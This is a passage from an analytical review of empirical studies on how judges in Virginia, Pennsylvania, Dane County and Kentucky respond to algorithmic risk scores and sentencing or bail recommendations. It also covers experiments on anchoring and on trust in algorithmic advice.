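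If that is right, judges could depart from the recommendation without being mistaken about risk. They could accept that a 20-year-old was likely to reoffend and still think he deserved less punishment. A defence lawyer who makes that argument is objecting to the score's relevance. The data suggest that judges were receptive to the argument, whether or not a lawyer raised it.

The result for unemployed defendants is more surprising. Judges might have seen losing a job as a hardship, or thought that treatment would help more than jail. The result could also be partly an artefact, because among defendants with the same total score, those who received points for unemployment would tend to have shorter criminal records, as young defendants do. The difference is small, and the study cannot show which explanation is right.

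The most troubling result is the racial difference, half of which remains when Stevenson and Doleac compare people with the same guidelines recommendation who appeared before the same judge. The second risk prediction in the table comes from their machine-learning tool, which includes race. They used it to test whether judges were estimating the risk of reoffending more accurately than the form did. Adding it barely changed the remaining racial difference, so better prediction by judges is unlikely to explain it.

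That leaves racial bias by judges, but also prosecutors' plea offers, the quality of defence lawyers and facts about the crime that the data omit. Some of these other factors could also involve bias. In a version of their abstract reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Stevenson and Doleac state that judges were more likely to follow recommendations of leniency for white defendants than for black defendants.

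This does not show that the form made racial disparities worse, because Virginia's judges already sentenced black defendants more harshly. The published statewide estimate is that sentences for eligible black defendants rose by 0.6 months relative to white defendants after the form was introduced. That difference could be due to chance, but the true increase could also be more than a month. The working paper did find that the gap grew among the judges who responded most to the low-risk label. Judges' freedom to depart is supposed to protect defendants from a bad score, but black defendants in Virginia appear to have benefited less from it.

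### If every judge had followed the form

Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the form's recommendation. This was difficult because the form never specifies the alternative to prison, so a defendant who avoids a prison term might go home or serve a year in jail. They tried several rules for assigning the alternative, and the published appendix gives these results.

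| Rule for the simulated sentences | Change in share incarcerated | Change in sentence length |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody rated low risk is incarcerated | 19 points lower | 40% shorter |
| Low-risk defendants facing jail go free, and those facing prison get 12 months in jail | 7 points lower | 12% shorter |
| As in the row above, and high-risk defendants get the average sentence for their score and guidelines recommendation | 5 points higher | 20% shorter |
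| Nobody rated low risk is incarcerated, and high-risk defendants get that same average | 7 points lower | 51% shorter |

In the published abstract, Stevenson and Doleac say the simulations show that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration. Three of the four simulated rules support this claim. The fourth probably doesn't because it gives every high scorer the average sentence, which sends to jail some people whom judges had spared custody.

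The reduction would have come with harsher sentencing of young defendants. In the working paper, the form's introduction raised the chance of incarceration for people under 23 by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants and lengthened their sentences by 12%. Full compliance would have raised the chance of incarceration by 15 points and lengthened sentences by 53%. The published appendix gives a range of 8 to 16 points for full compliance, depending on the rule. For everyone under 30, it reports an actual increase of 3.5 points and a simulated increase of 9.4 points under full compliance.

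Judges who departed from the form therefore protected many young people from risk scores raised by their age. They also sent many low-risk older people to jail or prison against the form's recommendation, so human review did not consistently protect defendants.

The simulation makes the doubtful assumption that everyone else would have behaved as before. If a single point decided whether a client went to prison, defence lawyers would dispute entries they now let pass, and prosecutors would have more reason to bargain over the charges that determine who qualifies.

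### What Virginia's judges said

Between November 2017 and January 2018, Garrett and Monahan also mailed an anonymous questionnaire to all 161 judges of the courts that try felonies in Virginia, and 85 (53%) replied. That response rate is high for a survey of judges, though the judges who replied may have been more interested in the subject than those who did not.

About eight in ten judges thought that sentences for drug and property offenders should take account of the risk of reoffending, and the same proportion said they were familiar with the form. About half said they always or almost always considered its results, and another third said they usually did. About half said they relied equally on the form and their own experience, while a third relied mainly on experience. One judge, who compared using the worksheets to visiting a psychic, reported paying them very little attention.

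These answers are consistent with the high rate of refusals, because a judge can consider a recommendation and still reject it. Many judges said they had nowhere to send people. Seven in ten rated the alternatives in their area, such as drug treatment, as less than adequate, and three-quarters said more programmes would change their sentencing. One judge described a 13-week wait for a first mental health appointment.

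The sentencing records partly support them. Courts in areas with more mental health and drug treatment gave more alternative sentences. *Risk and Resources*, based on 24 interviews about Virginia's form, also found that local programmes influenced how judges used it. A defendant in a county with no treatment places may still go to jail despite having the right score and a good lawyer. Correcting an entry on the form would not help, though a lawyer who found a place in a neighbouring county might change the judge's mind.

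The survey also asked about requiring judges to give a written reason when they deny a low-risk defendant an alternative, a reform that would bear directly on the right to challenge. Six in ten judges expected the requirement to increase the use of alternatives, but two-thirds opposed it, and several complained about the extra work. One estimated that an explanation would take three to ten minutes.

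That objection looks weak on the 2016 figures. Judges denied 1,963 low-risk defendants an alternative that year. Explaining every refusal would have taken between 98 and 327 hours across the state, or roughly 40 minutes to two hours per judge for the year. Each of those defendants would have learned why the judge had rejected a recommendation in their favour. Judges predicted that giving reasons would lead to more alternatives, which suggests that they would not make some refusals if they had to explain them in writing.

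Garrett and Monahan report that there was almost no training and that some judges were not fully aware that risk assessment was available. They also observed that prosecutors often left the scores out of plea negotiations, which may matter more than anything that happens at the hearing. If the two sides have agreed on six months in jail before the judge reads the file, a recommendation for diversion comes too late to help unless the defence lawyer has already used it in the negotiations.

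### Pennsylvania's prompt to find out more

Pennsylvania's legislature mandated a sentencing risk tool in 2010, and courts began receiving its output in July 2020. *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) reports that the tool scores defendants from 0 to 18, adding points for age, sex, earlier convictions, type of offence and any juvenile record. A defendant under 21 gets 5 points for age, and one over 49 gets none. The tool covers people who plead guilty without an agreed sentence or are convicted at trial, except in drink-driving cases.

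Judges in Pennsylvania never see the defendant's risk score. The state's sentencing commission received more than 100 public submissions, most of them hostile, and gradually removed the parts of the tool that drew the most criticism. An earlier design would have shown the judge where the defendant fell in the range of scores. The final design prints a small box on the guidelines form, which reads "Additional Information" if the score is low or high and "NA" if it is in the middle.

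The words in the box are a recommendation to learn more about the defendant, usually by ordering a presentence report, which Pennsylvania's judges do not do in every case. The commission hoped that the reports would help judges identify people suited to an alternative sentence. A judge who disregarded the box was therefore declining to collect more information, not rejecting a proposed punishment, which is almost the reverse of what critics of automated sentencing usually fear.

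Pruss interviewed 15 judges in five counties, three probation officers and four current or former members of the commission's staff. (Her abstract gives the total as 23, one more than this list.) Only two of the judges regularly consulted the tool, and neither could remember it affecting a decision to order a report. Five called it "useless" or "worthless". Several asked her to show them where on the form the recommendation appeared. One could not believe that such a tool was in use in the county and telephoned a supervising judge during the interview.

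Pruss approached 86 judges, and her sample is small and far from random. She also discloses that she supports campaigns against such technology. But judges who already knew about risk tools were probably more willing to talk to her, and even they ignored this one. The commission, which had good reason to hope for a different result, found in its own analysis that judges' decisions to order reports were no more consistent with the tool's advice than before.

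Most of the judges had practical reasons. They had settled habits about when to order a report and did not change them because of a box on a form. The commission's training had coincided with the start of the pandemic, so many judges never learned what the box meant. About half worried that relying on a formula would mean ignoring the defendant's humanity, and some raised racial bias, but Pruss found that these were usually secondary reasons. Even judges who liked risk assessment in general saw no use for this version. Her evidence supports her conclusion that the judges were not simply hostile to algorithms.

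How much a defendant lost depended on the judge. Some judges ordered a report after every trial, so the prompt made no difference. Others almost never ordered one, and a low-risk defendant in their courts could be sentenced without the written background that the tool was meant to bring in. That background occasionally affected the sentence. For instance, judges told Pruss that a report could lead them to go below the guidelines when a criminal record was very old.

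The loss was probably small in most cases. Judges said reports rarely changed their minds, and in Philadelphia and Allegheny, Pennsylvania's two most populous counties, the reports contain little that a judge could not learn by talking to the defendant. A conversation is a fair substitute only if the judge asks the right questions and the defendant can answer them. But a report can take 60 days or longer. One judge refused to leave a defendant in jail for eight more weeks "because some computer program said so." That refusal may have been the most helpful response for someone facing a short sentence.

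Judges who were indifferent to the commission's tool could still give weight to other risk scores. In some Pennsylvania counties, probation officers put a different and more detailed risk assessment into the presentence report, and in one county they also recommend a sentence. One judge, a self-described "cheerleader" for risk assessment, preferred the county's own tool to the commission's.

### What a departure can hide

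Virginia's data do not show why a judge sent a low-risk defendant to jail despite a recommendation for diversion. One such defendant might live in a county with no drug programme. Another might have committed a fraud that ruined an elderly victim, which is not recorded on the form. A third might be black, and the judge would have diverted a white defendant with the same file. Stevenson and Doleac can compare defendants who match on recorded facts, but they cannot tell whether a remaining difference in sentencing comes from an unrecorded fact or a judge's bias.

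A departure from the recommendation may not have been the judge's choice. When the sentence came from a plea agreement, the departure was partly the prosecutor's decision. The sentencing record also looks the same whether a judge never noticed the recommendation or considered it carefully and rejected it. Pruss's interviews are valuable because they found judges who had never noticed it, which sentencing data could not have shown.

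Judges can explain their aims in surveys and interviews, but their answers depend on what they remember and are willing to admit. Virginia judges would be unlikely, for example, to list race as a reason for refusing diversion. Garrett and Monahan's survey was anonymous, which probably made the answers franker, but it also means nobody can check whether the judges who claimed to consider every score sentenced differently from those who ignored the worksheets.

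None of these studies reports whether the defence had objected to a score, corrected an entry or supplied new information. Much of this would be missing from Virginia's files anyway, because the commission receives the forms after sentencing. If a lawyer has a wrongly entered conviction removed before the hearing, the final form will probably show only the corrected score, and a judge who then grants diversion is counted as agreeing with the tool. A judge who grants diversion because the lawyer has persuaded them that a high-scoring client has changed is counted as departing from it.

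## What bail decisions show about deference, including a randomised trial

Researchers have run a randomised trial of a risk tool in a working court in Dane County, Wisconsin, though for bail decisions rather than sentencing. The judge agreed with the tool in about 70% of cases without seeing its recommendation, and in about 76% after seeing it. A study of bail in Kentucky found a much larger effect when the state began recommending release without a payment.

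### Why researchers study bail

Shortly after an arrest, a judge decides what the defendant must do to be released before trial. The judge mainly considers whether the defendant will miss court or commit a new crime. A sentencing judge must also decide how much punishment the offence deserves, and no later event can prove that decision right or wrong. Bail outcomes occur before the case ends, so researchers can collect them fairly quickly. Courts also make large numbers of bail decisions, and some have introduced or withheld recommendations in ways that allow a fair comparison.

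Bail differs from sentencing in ways that limit what these studies can show about sentencing. A bail hearing is much shorter, and the judge has no presentence report. The defendant has not been convicted, and the court can change the bail terms later. A judge with a few minutes and little information may rely on a score more than one who has read a full report. A bail tool also predicts roughly what the judge is trying to predict, whereas a sentencing judge can accept a risk score and still think it has little bearing on the punishment.

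*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) cites research showing that detention before trial affects the likelihood of conviction. A wrong bail score could therefore harm a defendant long before sentencing.

### How the Dane County trial worked

The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment, the nine-factor checklist described earlier. It rates the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime from 1 to 6, and adds a warning flag for violent crime. A fixed formula combines these results with local policy to recommend either a signature bond or cash bail. A defendant with a signature bond promises to return to court and pays nothing, while one with cash bail must deposit money to be released.

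*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial in which a court clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived and staff calculated the scores for all of them. The judge received a printout of the scores, the recommendation and the supporting criminal history for even-numbered cases, and no printout for odd-numbered ones. Only the clerk knew the pending numbers, so prosecutors could not steer a case into either group.

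In both groups, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident. The defence lawyer sometimes described the defendant's job, family and time in the area, and the prosecutor sometimes added details about the arrest or the criminal record. The judge was free to ignore the recommendation.

According to a county memo, Clark-Bernhardt's *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (2019), staff attached the printout to the file in time for the hearing and made it available to the lawyers on both sides. The trial therefore measured the effect of introducing the tool into the courtroom, including the effect of anything the lawyers said about it. A defence lawyer who persuaded the judge to reject a high score would have reduced the tool's measured influence. The trial did not also randomise whether the defence saw the printout, although doing so would have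 directly tested the value of a challenge.

The county enrolled cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The interim analyses cover 1,891 of them, about 40% of the total, and include only each person's first arrest in the study.

The number of people who made the decisions is unclear. Imai and colleagues usually refer to "the judge," while the Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* refers to court commissioners, the judicial officers who handle first appearances in the county. If only one or two people made most of the decisions, the trial could reliably measure how they used the tool but tell us little about how others would use it, even with a large number of cases.

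### Agreement without seeing the recommendation

The group without printouts shows how often the judge agrees with a recommendation they haven't seen, which court statistics cannot show. The table uses counts from *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024).

| Judge's decision | Recommendation withheld (943 cases) | Recommendation shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
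| Signature bond, as the tool recommended | 510 | 543 |
| Cash bail, as the tool recommended | 149 | 173 |
| Signature bond, though the tool recommended cash bail | 195 | 162 |
| Cash bail, though the tool recommended a signature bond | 89 | 70 |
| Agreement rate | 69.9% | 75.5% |

The judge often agreed with the tool even without the printout, for two main reasons. Most of the judge's decisions and most of the tool's recommendations were for signature bonds, so the two would have matched about 57% of the time even if the recommendations had been assigned at random. Both also depended on some of the same facts, especially the criminal record, which accounts for much of the remaining agreement.

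Showing the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, though allowing for chance, the true increase could be from about 2 to 10 points. Most of the 75.5% agreement would therefore have occurred anyway.

Imai and colleagues had looked at the judge's decisions without separating them by recommendation, and found little overall effect. The judge gave exactly 705 signature bonds in each group, but the table shows that the printout made some decisions harsher and others more lenient, and these changes cancelled out. When the tool recommended cash bail, the judge imposed it in 43% of cases without the printout and 52% with it. When the tool recommended a signature bond, the share of defendants who got one rose from 85% without the printout to 89% with it.

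The comparison may slightly understate the tool's influence. The same judge handled cases with and without the printout, and a nine-factor checklist is easy to learn. After seeing a few hundred printouts, the judge might start applying the same weights from memory when no printout was available, which would make the two groups look more alike. Imai and colleagues assume that one case did not affect another, and they report evidence that supports this assumption.

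The early results also suggested that the printout made decisions more lenient for women, whatever their risk, and harsher for some high-risk men, although the tool does not take sex into account. The sample included only 400 women, so this pattern may be due to chance. Imai and colleagues found no clear racial difference in the printout's effect.

### Whether the recommendation reduced mistakes

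A judge who agrees with a tool more often could be learning from it or copying its mistakes. To find out which, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) define two errors in the published version of the paper: giving a signature bond to someone who then commits a new crime, and imposing cash bail on someone who would not have committed one if given a signature bond.

Court records show how often people on signature bonds commit new crimes. They cannot show how often cash bail is unnecessary, because nobody knows what those defendants would have done with a signature bond. Random assignment gets around this problem. About the same share of people in each group should be safe to release on a signature bond. Each of these people receives either a signature bond, in which case the records show that they stayed out of trouble, or unnecessary cash bail. If the first number rises when the judge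 sees the tool, the second must fall by the same amount:

change in unnecessary cash bail = −(change in signature bonds with no new crime)

In Imai and colleagues' earlier version of the data, signature bonds followed by a new crime made up 22.4% of cases without the printout and 21.3% with it. Signature bonds with no new crime rose from 52.4% to 53.1%, so unnecessary cash bail must have fallen by about 0.7 points. The two kinds of error together fell by about 1.7 points. The margin of error is roughly 7 points either way, so the tool may have had no effect on errors. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no significant improvement, using slightly updated data and a more elaborate method.

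This result does not rule out deference. The printout changed a net of fewer than 6 decisions in every 100. Even if all of those changes had been mistakes, the total error rate would have risen by less than 6 points, which is within that margin. Ben-Michael and colleagues also checked whether seeing the tool helped the judge choose which recommendations to reject, and found no clear improvement.

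### The tool without the judge

No defendant in the trial had bail set by the tool alone, but the researchers knew what it would have recommended in every case, so they could calculate the best and worst results it might have produced. They found that following every recommendation would have led to substantially more unnecessary cash bail than the judge imposed without the tool, with no clear difference in how often people released on signature bonds committed new crimes.

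The tool recommended cash bail for about 35% of defendants, while the judge imposed it on about 25%. When they disagreed, the judge was usually more lenient, so the judge's departures protected many defendants. In Malaysia, by contrast, both known departures increased the sentence.

Whether the judge did better overall than the tool depends on how much weight someone gives to each error. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that the judge was clearly better for anyone who considers unnecessary cash bail at least 1.78 times as bad as a new crime by someone on a signature bond. At lower values, the result is inconclusive. Many people would consider the new crime worse, so for them the abstract's claim that replacing the judge "yields worse classification performance" is too strong. But the tool was never clearly better, even when the researchers treated a new crime as 100 times worse than unnecessary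 cash bail. The 2024 version also found that the tool alone made significantly more errors in total when the outcome was a missed court date or a violent crime.

Ben-Michael and colleagues worked out when the judge would benefit from seeing the printout. Their best rule would provide it only when the two scores were relatively high and the tool had flagged a risk of violence. This would prevent only about one error per 100 cases. They also used Llama 3, a language model that newer ones have surpassed, to make bail recommendations from the same inputs. Its recommendations too were harsher than the judge's decisions, but it did not have the police account or anything the lawyers said.

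### The full trial found a clearer effect on decisions

In January 2024, the county received a summary of the completed trial, Danser, Greiner and colleagues' *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (2024). It uses more data than Ben-Michael and colleagues' paper, although that paper was published later, in 2025. The summary reports that the tool moved decisions towards its recommendations by a modest but statistically significant amount.

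The effect was clearest among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime. The share who received a signature bond fell from 58% without the printout to 45% with it. Showing the tool to the court therefore meant that roughly 13 in every 100 defendants with this score had to deposit money to be released, in most cases $500 or less.

The change in decisions did not reduce crime. With the tool, 28% of defendants committed a new crime, compared with 27% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The tool also had no significant effect on violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail before trial or measures of racial fairness. Claims that the trial found "no effect" are accurate only for these outcomes, because the tool did change the judge's decisions.

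Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. One is that the scores predicted poorly in Dane County. Among people who spent at least a day out of jail before their case ended, those with high scores for missing court were only modestly more likely to miss it. The other is that bail rarely changed behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would have behaved differently because of the bail decision, so even perfect predictions could not have helped much.

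The paper on the trial concludes that the tool did no harm. That is reasonable for the outcomes measured, but it overlooks the position of an individual defendant. Someone who had to borrow $500 because of a score that predicted poorly had good reason to object, even if the average number of days in jail stayed the same. The trial also gave local defence lawyers evidence about the tool's validity from thousands of cases in their own county, which is usually hard to get.

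### Separating the recommendation from the score in Kentucky

The Dane County printout combined scores, a recommendation and the defendant's criminal history, so the trial cannot show which of them influenced the judge. Kentucky makes it possible to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the score, because judges there could already learn a defendant's risk level before the state began recommending how to respond to it.

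Within 24 hours of an arrest, a court officer telephoned a judge, described the defendant and the alleged offence, and received a decision in a few minutes. Albright's account of these calls mentions the officer and the judge but no defence lawyer. The officer calculated a risk score from 0 to 24 using yes-or-no questions, mostly about criminal history. Scores of 0 to 5 were low risk, 6 to 13 moderate, and 14 or more high. The judge heard the risk level but not the score.

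In June 2011, a new state law recommended that judges not require money bail from low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, but made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. The risk scoring stayed the same. A judge could reject the recommendation by giving the officer a reason, which could be as brief as "flight risk."

Albright compared about 131,000 first bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. Before the law, 31% of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants received lenient bail, meaning release without a payment. Afterwards, their rate rose about 15 percentage points relative to that of the high-risk group, an increase of about 50%. Lenient bail became more common at every score from 0 to 13.

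The 50% figure is an upper limit on the effect of the recommendation. The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had previously been optional, so some of the increase may come from judges who started paying attention to it. Albright used the cut-off between moderate and high risk to separate the two effects.

After the law took effect, defendants just below that cut-off were 12.7 percentage points more likely to receive lenient bail than those just above it. Besides the recommendation, those just below also had a better risk label and were less likely to have an earlier felony conviction. But both of those differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 points. Subtracting the earlier gap leaves about 6 points for the recommendation. Only 16% of people just above the cut-off received lenient bail, so 6 points is an increase of about 40%.

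Some of those 6 points could still reflect greater attention to the risk levels. To estimate how often judges had already used the levels, Albright looked at the cut-off between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The gap there grew by 2.0 points after the law, to 9.9 points. This suggests that judges had used the levels in about 80% of cases before the law required it. Allowing for the remaining 20% puts the recommendation's own effect at 30% to 40% for defendants near the high-risk cut-off.

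Albright found that lenient bail also rose by about 15 points for people accused of misdemeanours who had none of the tool's risk factors. Judges could see without a label that these people were low risk, so the recommendation seems to have changed decisions even when it added no new information about the defendant.

These results are strong for a study without random assignment, but they have weaknesses. The study has less than three months of data from before the law, so the earlier gap at the high-risk cut-off is uncertain. The estimate that judges had used the levels in 80% of cases depends on a 2-point change that could be due to chance. The law also changed other parts of the system. Albright excluded offences for which police had to start issuing citations instead of making arrests, but could not rule out other changes that affected lower-risk defendants differently.

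The legislature had also chosen the recommendation itself, and the law required judges to give a reason for rejecting it. Judges might have responded the same way if the legislature had made the recommendation without any software. Albright's estimate therefore shows the influence of an official recommendation based on a score, which is not necessarily deference to a machine.

Megan Stevenson had studied the same law in 2018. According to Albright, Stevenson's paper was one of the first to stress the gap between what a risk tool could achieve in theory and what happens when judges use it. Other researchers had estimated that letting an algorithm make bail decisions could cut jail populations by 42% without increasing crime. Stevenson measured the effect of Kentucky's changes as a package, whereas Albright tried to isolate the effect of the recommendation.

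Albright's 15-point increase is an average over about two years, so it is consistent with the decline in Kentucky judges' use of the scores mentioned earlier. Because of that decline, a court should not assume that the effect of a new recommendation will last.

### Protection from blame

Albright argues that a recommendation makes a visible mistake less damaging to the judge, which is similar to Stevenson and Doleac's idea of political cover in Virginia. If a judge releases someone who then commits a serious crime, everyone can see who made the decision, but if the defendant stays in jail because the judge demanded money, nobody can know whether release would have been safe. Judges who worry about criticism therefore have a reason to be harsh, unless they can say they followed the state's policy.

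In Albright's model, a judge requires money when:

chance of misconduct × cost of being blamed > chance of detention × cost of detaining someone

Suppose a judge thinks a defendant has a 20% chance of committing a crime if released without paying. The judge assigns a loss of 10 to being blamed for such a crime and a loss of 3 to keeping the defendant in jail. Requiring money has a 50% chance of keeping the defendant in jail. The expected loss is 2 for release without payment and 1.5 for money bail, so the judge requires money. If a recommendation to release reduces the loss from blame to 6, the expected loss from release falls to 1.2, and the judge chooses release even though their view of the defendant has not changed.

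If recommendations only provided information about risk, Kentucky's law should have had little effect on judges who already knew the risk level. The increase in leniency is good evidence that the recommendations also influenced judges in some other way, but it does not prove that judges wanted protection from blame. Leniency would also have increased if judges respected the legislature's wishes, found it easier to agree than to give a reason, or changed their view of how cautious to be because of the recommendation.

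Other evidence makes the blame explanation more plausible. Albright cites reports that judges in New York City said they had released people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a district attorney faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime, and critics pointed out that the bail was inconsistent with the risk assessment.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's 2023 study found that bail judges made harsher decisions after an unrelated local defendant was arrested for a violent crime, possibly in reaction to public scrutiny. This shows how a judge's departure from a recommendation can go wrong. A departure can improve on the algorithm if the judge knows something relevant that it left out, such as a new job or a threat to a witness. Another person's crime is not evidence about the defendant in court, so a harsher decision for that reason is likely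 to be worse.

If judges want protection from blame, correcting a wrong entry may not help a defendant much unless someone also reruns the score. In Kentucky, correcting the score by a single point could remove the "high risk" label and lead to a recommendation of release. But because the judge heard only the risk level, the judge and the defendant might not realise that the score was so close to the cut-off.

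### Why the effect was larger in Kentucky

The Kentucky and Dane County studies tested different changes, and the recommendations departed from existing practice much more in one than in the other. Kentucky's increase of about 15 points is therefore not necessarily inconsistent with Dane County's small average effect.

| | Dane County | Kentucky |
|---|---|---|
| What was new for judges | Scores, a recommendation and a printed criminal history | A recommendation, and a duty to consider the risk level |
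| Share of defendants with a lenient recommendation | 64% | About 90% |
| Share released without a payment beforehand or without the tool | 75% | About 32% |
| What a judge had to do to reject the recommendation | Nothing | Give a brief reason |
| Change after a lenient recommendation | From 85% to 89% released without a payment | Up about 15 points from 31% |

Kentucky had more room for change, which probably explains much of the difference. Even without the printout, Dane County's judge gave signature bonds to 85% of the people for whom the tool recommended them, so the rate could rise by 15 points at most. Kentucky's judges required money from most defendants, and the state told them not to in about nine cases out of ten. Kentucky's recommendations also all favoured leniency, so their effects could not cancel out as they did in Dane County.

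The source of the recommendation may also affect deference. A Kentucky judge could blame a state law if a release went badly. The Dane County tool may have offered less protection from blame, because it was part of an experiment and the judge still had to decide half the cases without it. Neither study tested this difference directly.

The Dane County trial has the stronger design because random assignment rules out most other explanations for its results. The Kentucky data cover far more cases, from courts across the state, and provide better evidence on the effect of the recommendation itself. Together they suggest that judges do not automatically follow recommendations, but that an official recommendation can have a large effect when it differs sharply from what judges were already doing. The 6-point effect of Virginia's sentencing form on incarceration at the cut-off is consistent with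 this.

Albright cites similar evidence from immigration detention. Hausman found that release rates at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement fell by 50% after the agency's tool stopped recommending release. The agency changed its risk predictions at the same time, so Hausman's study isolates the effect of the recommendation less well than Albright's.

The closest parallel from sentencing involves errors in guideline calculations. Albright reports that Bushway, Owens and Piehl compared similar cases in which officials had miscalculated the recommended sentence. Recommendations that were wrongly high or low affected the sentences judges imposed. These were traditional guidelines rather than risk scores, but they were also advisory. The judges' power to reject them did not fully protect defendants from the errors, so a lawyer who found an error before the hearing would have had a real chance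 of changing the sentence.

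## Experiments that give people a recommendation and measure the change

In an experiment, researchers write a case, give some readers a score or a suggested term, withhold it from others, and compare the decisions. All readers get the same facts about the case, so a difference too large for chance must come from the score or suggested term. Researchers who study real courts often have to wait for a new law or an official's mistake before they can measure a recommendation's effect. Experiments with judges show that a score or a number can change a sentence, sometimes by months. But the judges in these experiments decide alone, on paper, and no defendant responds to the recommendation.

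### The same score for a poor defendant and an affluent one

In *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants* (2020), Skeem, Scurich and Monahan gave 340 judges with sentencing experience a written case about a man convicted of a drug offence. Each judge read one of four versions, assigned at random, and sentenced him to probation, jail or prison. Two versions described him as a casual construction worker who had dropped out of high school, and the other two as a computer technician with a degree. One version of each description also included risk assessment information, identical in both cases, that put him at moderate to high risk.

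The table gives the probability that a judge chose jail or prison. The figures come from Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice*, a summary that quotes the article at length.

| Defendant | Without risk information | With risk information | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relatively poor | 45.8% | 61.2% | 15.4 points higher |
| Relatively affluent | 59.5% | 44.4% | 15.1 points lower |

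Averaged over the two men, the chance of incarceration was about 53% with or without the score, so anyone who ignored wealth would have concluded that the score had no effect. Harsher and more lenient changes cancelled out in a similar way in the early Dane County results.

If the four groups were about equal in size, each had roughly 85 judges. Chance alone would produce a 15-point gap between two groups that small about one time in twenty, so neither change in the table is strong evidence by itself. The reversal is more convincing because the two changes differ by 30 points, and chance alone would produce a difference that large less than one time in a hundred. The reversal also remained after Skeem and colleagues controlled for each judge's sex, race, political orientation and jurisdiction. But they had tentatively predicted that the score would not change how judges treated wealth, so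 the finding needs repeating before a court relies on it.

Their explanation is that poverty affects judgments of blame and of future risk in opposite directions. A judge may see a hard life as partly excusing the crime but also as a reason to expect another, and a risk score directs attention to the future.

If that is right, a score can undermine a defence lawyer's mitigation even when every entry is correct. Suppose a lawyer tells the court that her client left school at 15 and has never had steady work. This might help him if there is no score in the file, but if there is one, it might confirm the judge's fear that he will reoffend. The lawyer would have no errors on the form to correct, so she would have to argue that the score has no bearing on how much he is to blame. Skeem and colleagues did not include a lawyer's argument, so nobody knows whether it would have restored the leniency.

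They wrote the case so that probation and incarceration were both reasonable, because irrelevant facts are most likely to matter in such cases. They accept that the effect may not extend to other offences, low-risk defendants or judges with less discretion. They also accept that it would probably be weaker in a real courtroom, where judges have more information. They suggest that a score could influence even judges who explicitly reject it. Their experiment did not test this, but earlier studies of suggested prison terms come close to doing so.

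### Numbers that judges know are arbitrary

Englich (2006) describes anchoring as the shift of a numerical judgment towards a figure used in an earlier comparison. For instance, people who have just considered a high figure for the length of the river Elbe give higher estimates of its length than those who have considered a low one.

Sentences behave in much the same way. Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, in *Anchoring effect*, describe an experiment in which judges sentenced an identical crime after considering a prosecutor's demand of either 34 months or 12 months. A computer science student played the prosecutor, so the demand carried no legal expertise. Judges who considered the higher demand gave sentences almost 8 months longer. A simple ratio expresses the strength of the pull:

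pull = difference between the sentences ÷ difference between the demands = 8 ÷ 22 ≈ 0.36

Each extra month in the demand therefore added about a third of a month to the sentence. This is a pull of about a third, on a scale where 0 means the judge ignored the number and 1 means the judge copied it.

*Playing dice with criminal sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006) reports three studies with legal professionals that ruled out one explanation for the judges' behaviour, that they assumed any prosecutor, even a student, had some reason for the figure. In the first study, the demand came from an irrelevant source. In the second, the researchers told participants that the number was random. In the third, participants produced the number themselves by throwing dice. Sentences moved towards the number in all three studies, and experienced participants were no better at resisting it. The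 researchers think a high number makes incriminating facts come to mind more easily. The judge then finds real reasons for a longer sentence and may not notice that the number prompted the search for them.

This matters more for software that suggests a prison term, as in Malaysia, than for an American risk score. A "High" rating does not specify a number of months, so it cannot influence a judge towards a particular figure as directly.

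The experiments imply that the timing of a correction matters for a defendant. Suppose the software suggests 14 months because the file includes someone else's conviction, and would suggest 10 without it. If each extra month suggested added 0.36 months to the sentence, seeing 14 instead of 10 would lengthen it by about six weeks. A judge who agrees at the hearing that the entry was wrong has still seen the 14-month figure. The corrected figure would also influence the judge, so part of the six weeks would probably disappear, but these studies cannot show how much. It is safer to settle the error before the judge opens the file, which the timetable in Federal Rule 32 allows.

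A defence lawyer can also respond to a recommended sentence with a lower one. Bystranowski and colleagues pooled the experiments on anchoring in legal decisions in a 2021 meta-analysis. According to Palo Alto University's *Anchoring effects might have undesirable consequences*, they found that a counter-anchor like this helps to some extent but does not substantially reduce the effect of the first number, which gives an advantage to whoever speaks first. When software shows a recommendation before anyone speaks, its recommendation is the first number. Anchoring was somewhat weaker in criminal cases than in civil ones, though the pattern was similar.

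That is the closest the experimental research comes to a defendant's reply, but it is not very close, because a counter-anchor is only a competing number. A lawyer who proves that a conviction belongs to someone else gives the judge a reason to discard the first number, which may work where a competing number does not.

### Advice from software compared with advice from people

Judges already take advice from probation officers and prosecutors, so deference to software is a new problem only if judges treat its advice differently. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite research from 1975 in which judges said they weighed many factors when setting bail but appeared to rely almost exclusively on the prosecutor's recommendation.

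*Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms* (Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments that compared advice from an algorithm with advice from a person. In late 2022, the researchers surveyed 1,019 people with experience in policing or law, including paralegals, lawyers, law students and judges.

| Decision | How much participants used the algorithm's advice |
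|---|---|
| Predicting future offences | More than advice from their peers or an experienced judge |
| Issuing a warrant based on facial recognition | More than information from anonymous informants or eyewitnesses |
| Setting a sentence after conviction | About as much as advice from a judge, but less than advice from a prosecutor or an experienced probation officer |

Participants also expressed doubts about algorithms but still used the advice. This is a reason to be cautious about judges' accounts of their own decisions. The judge who sentenced Eric Loomis in Wisconsin later said that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, but he could have sincerely believed this and been mistaken.

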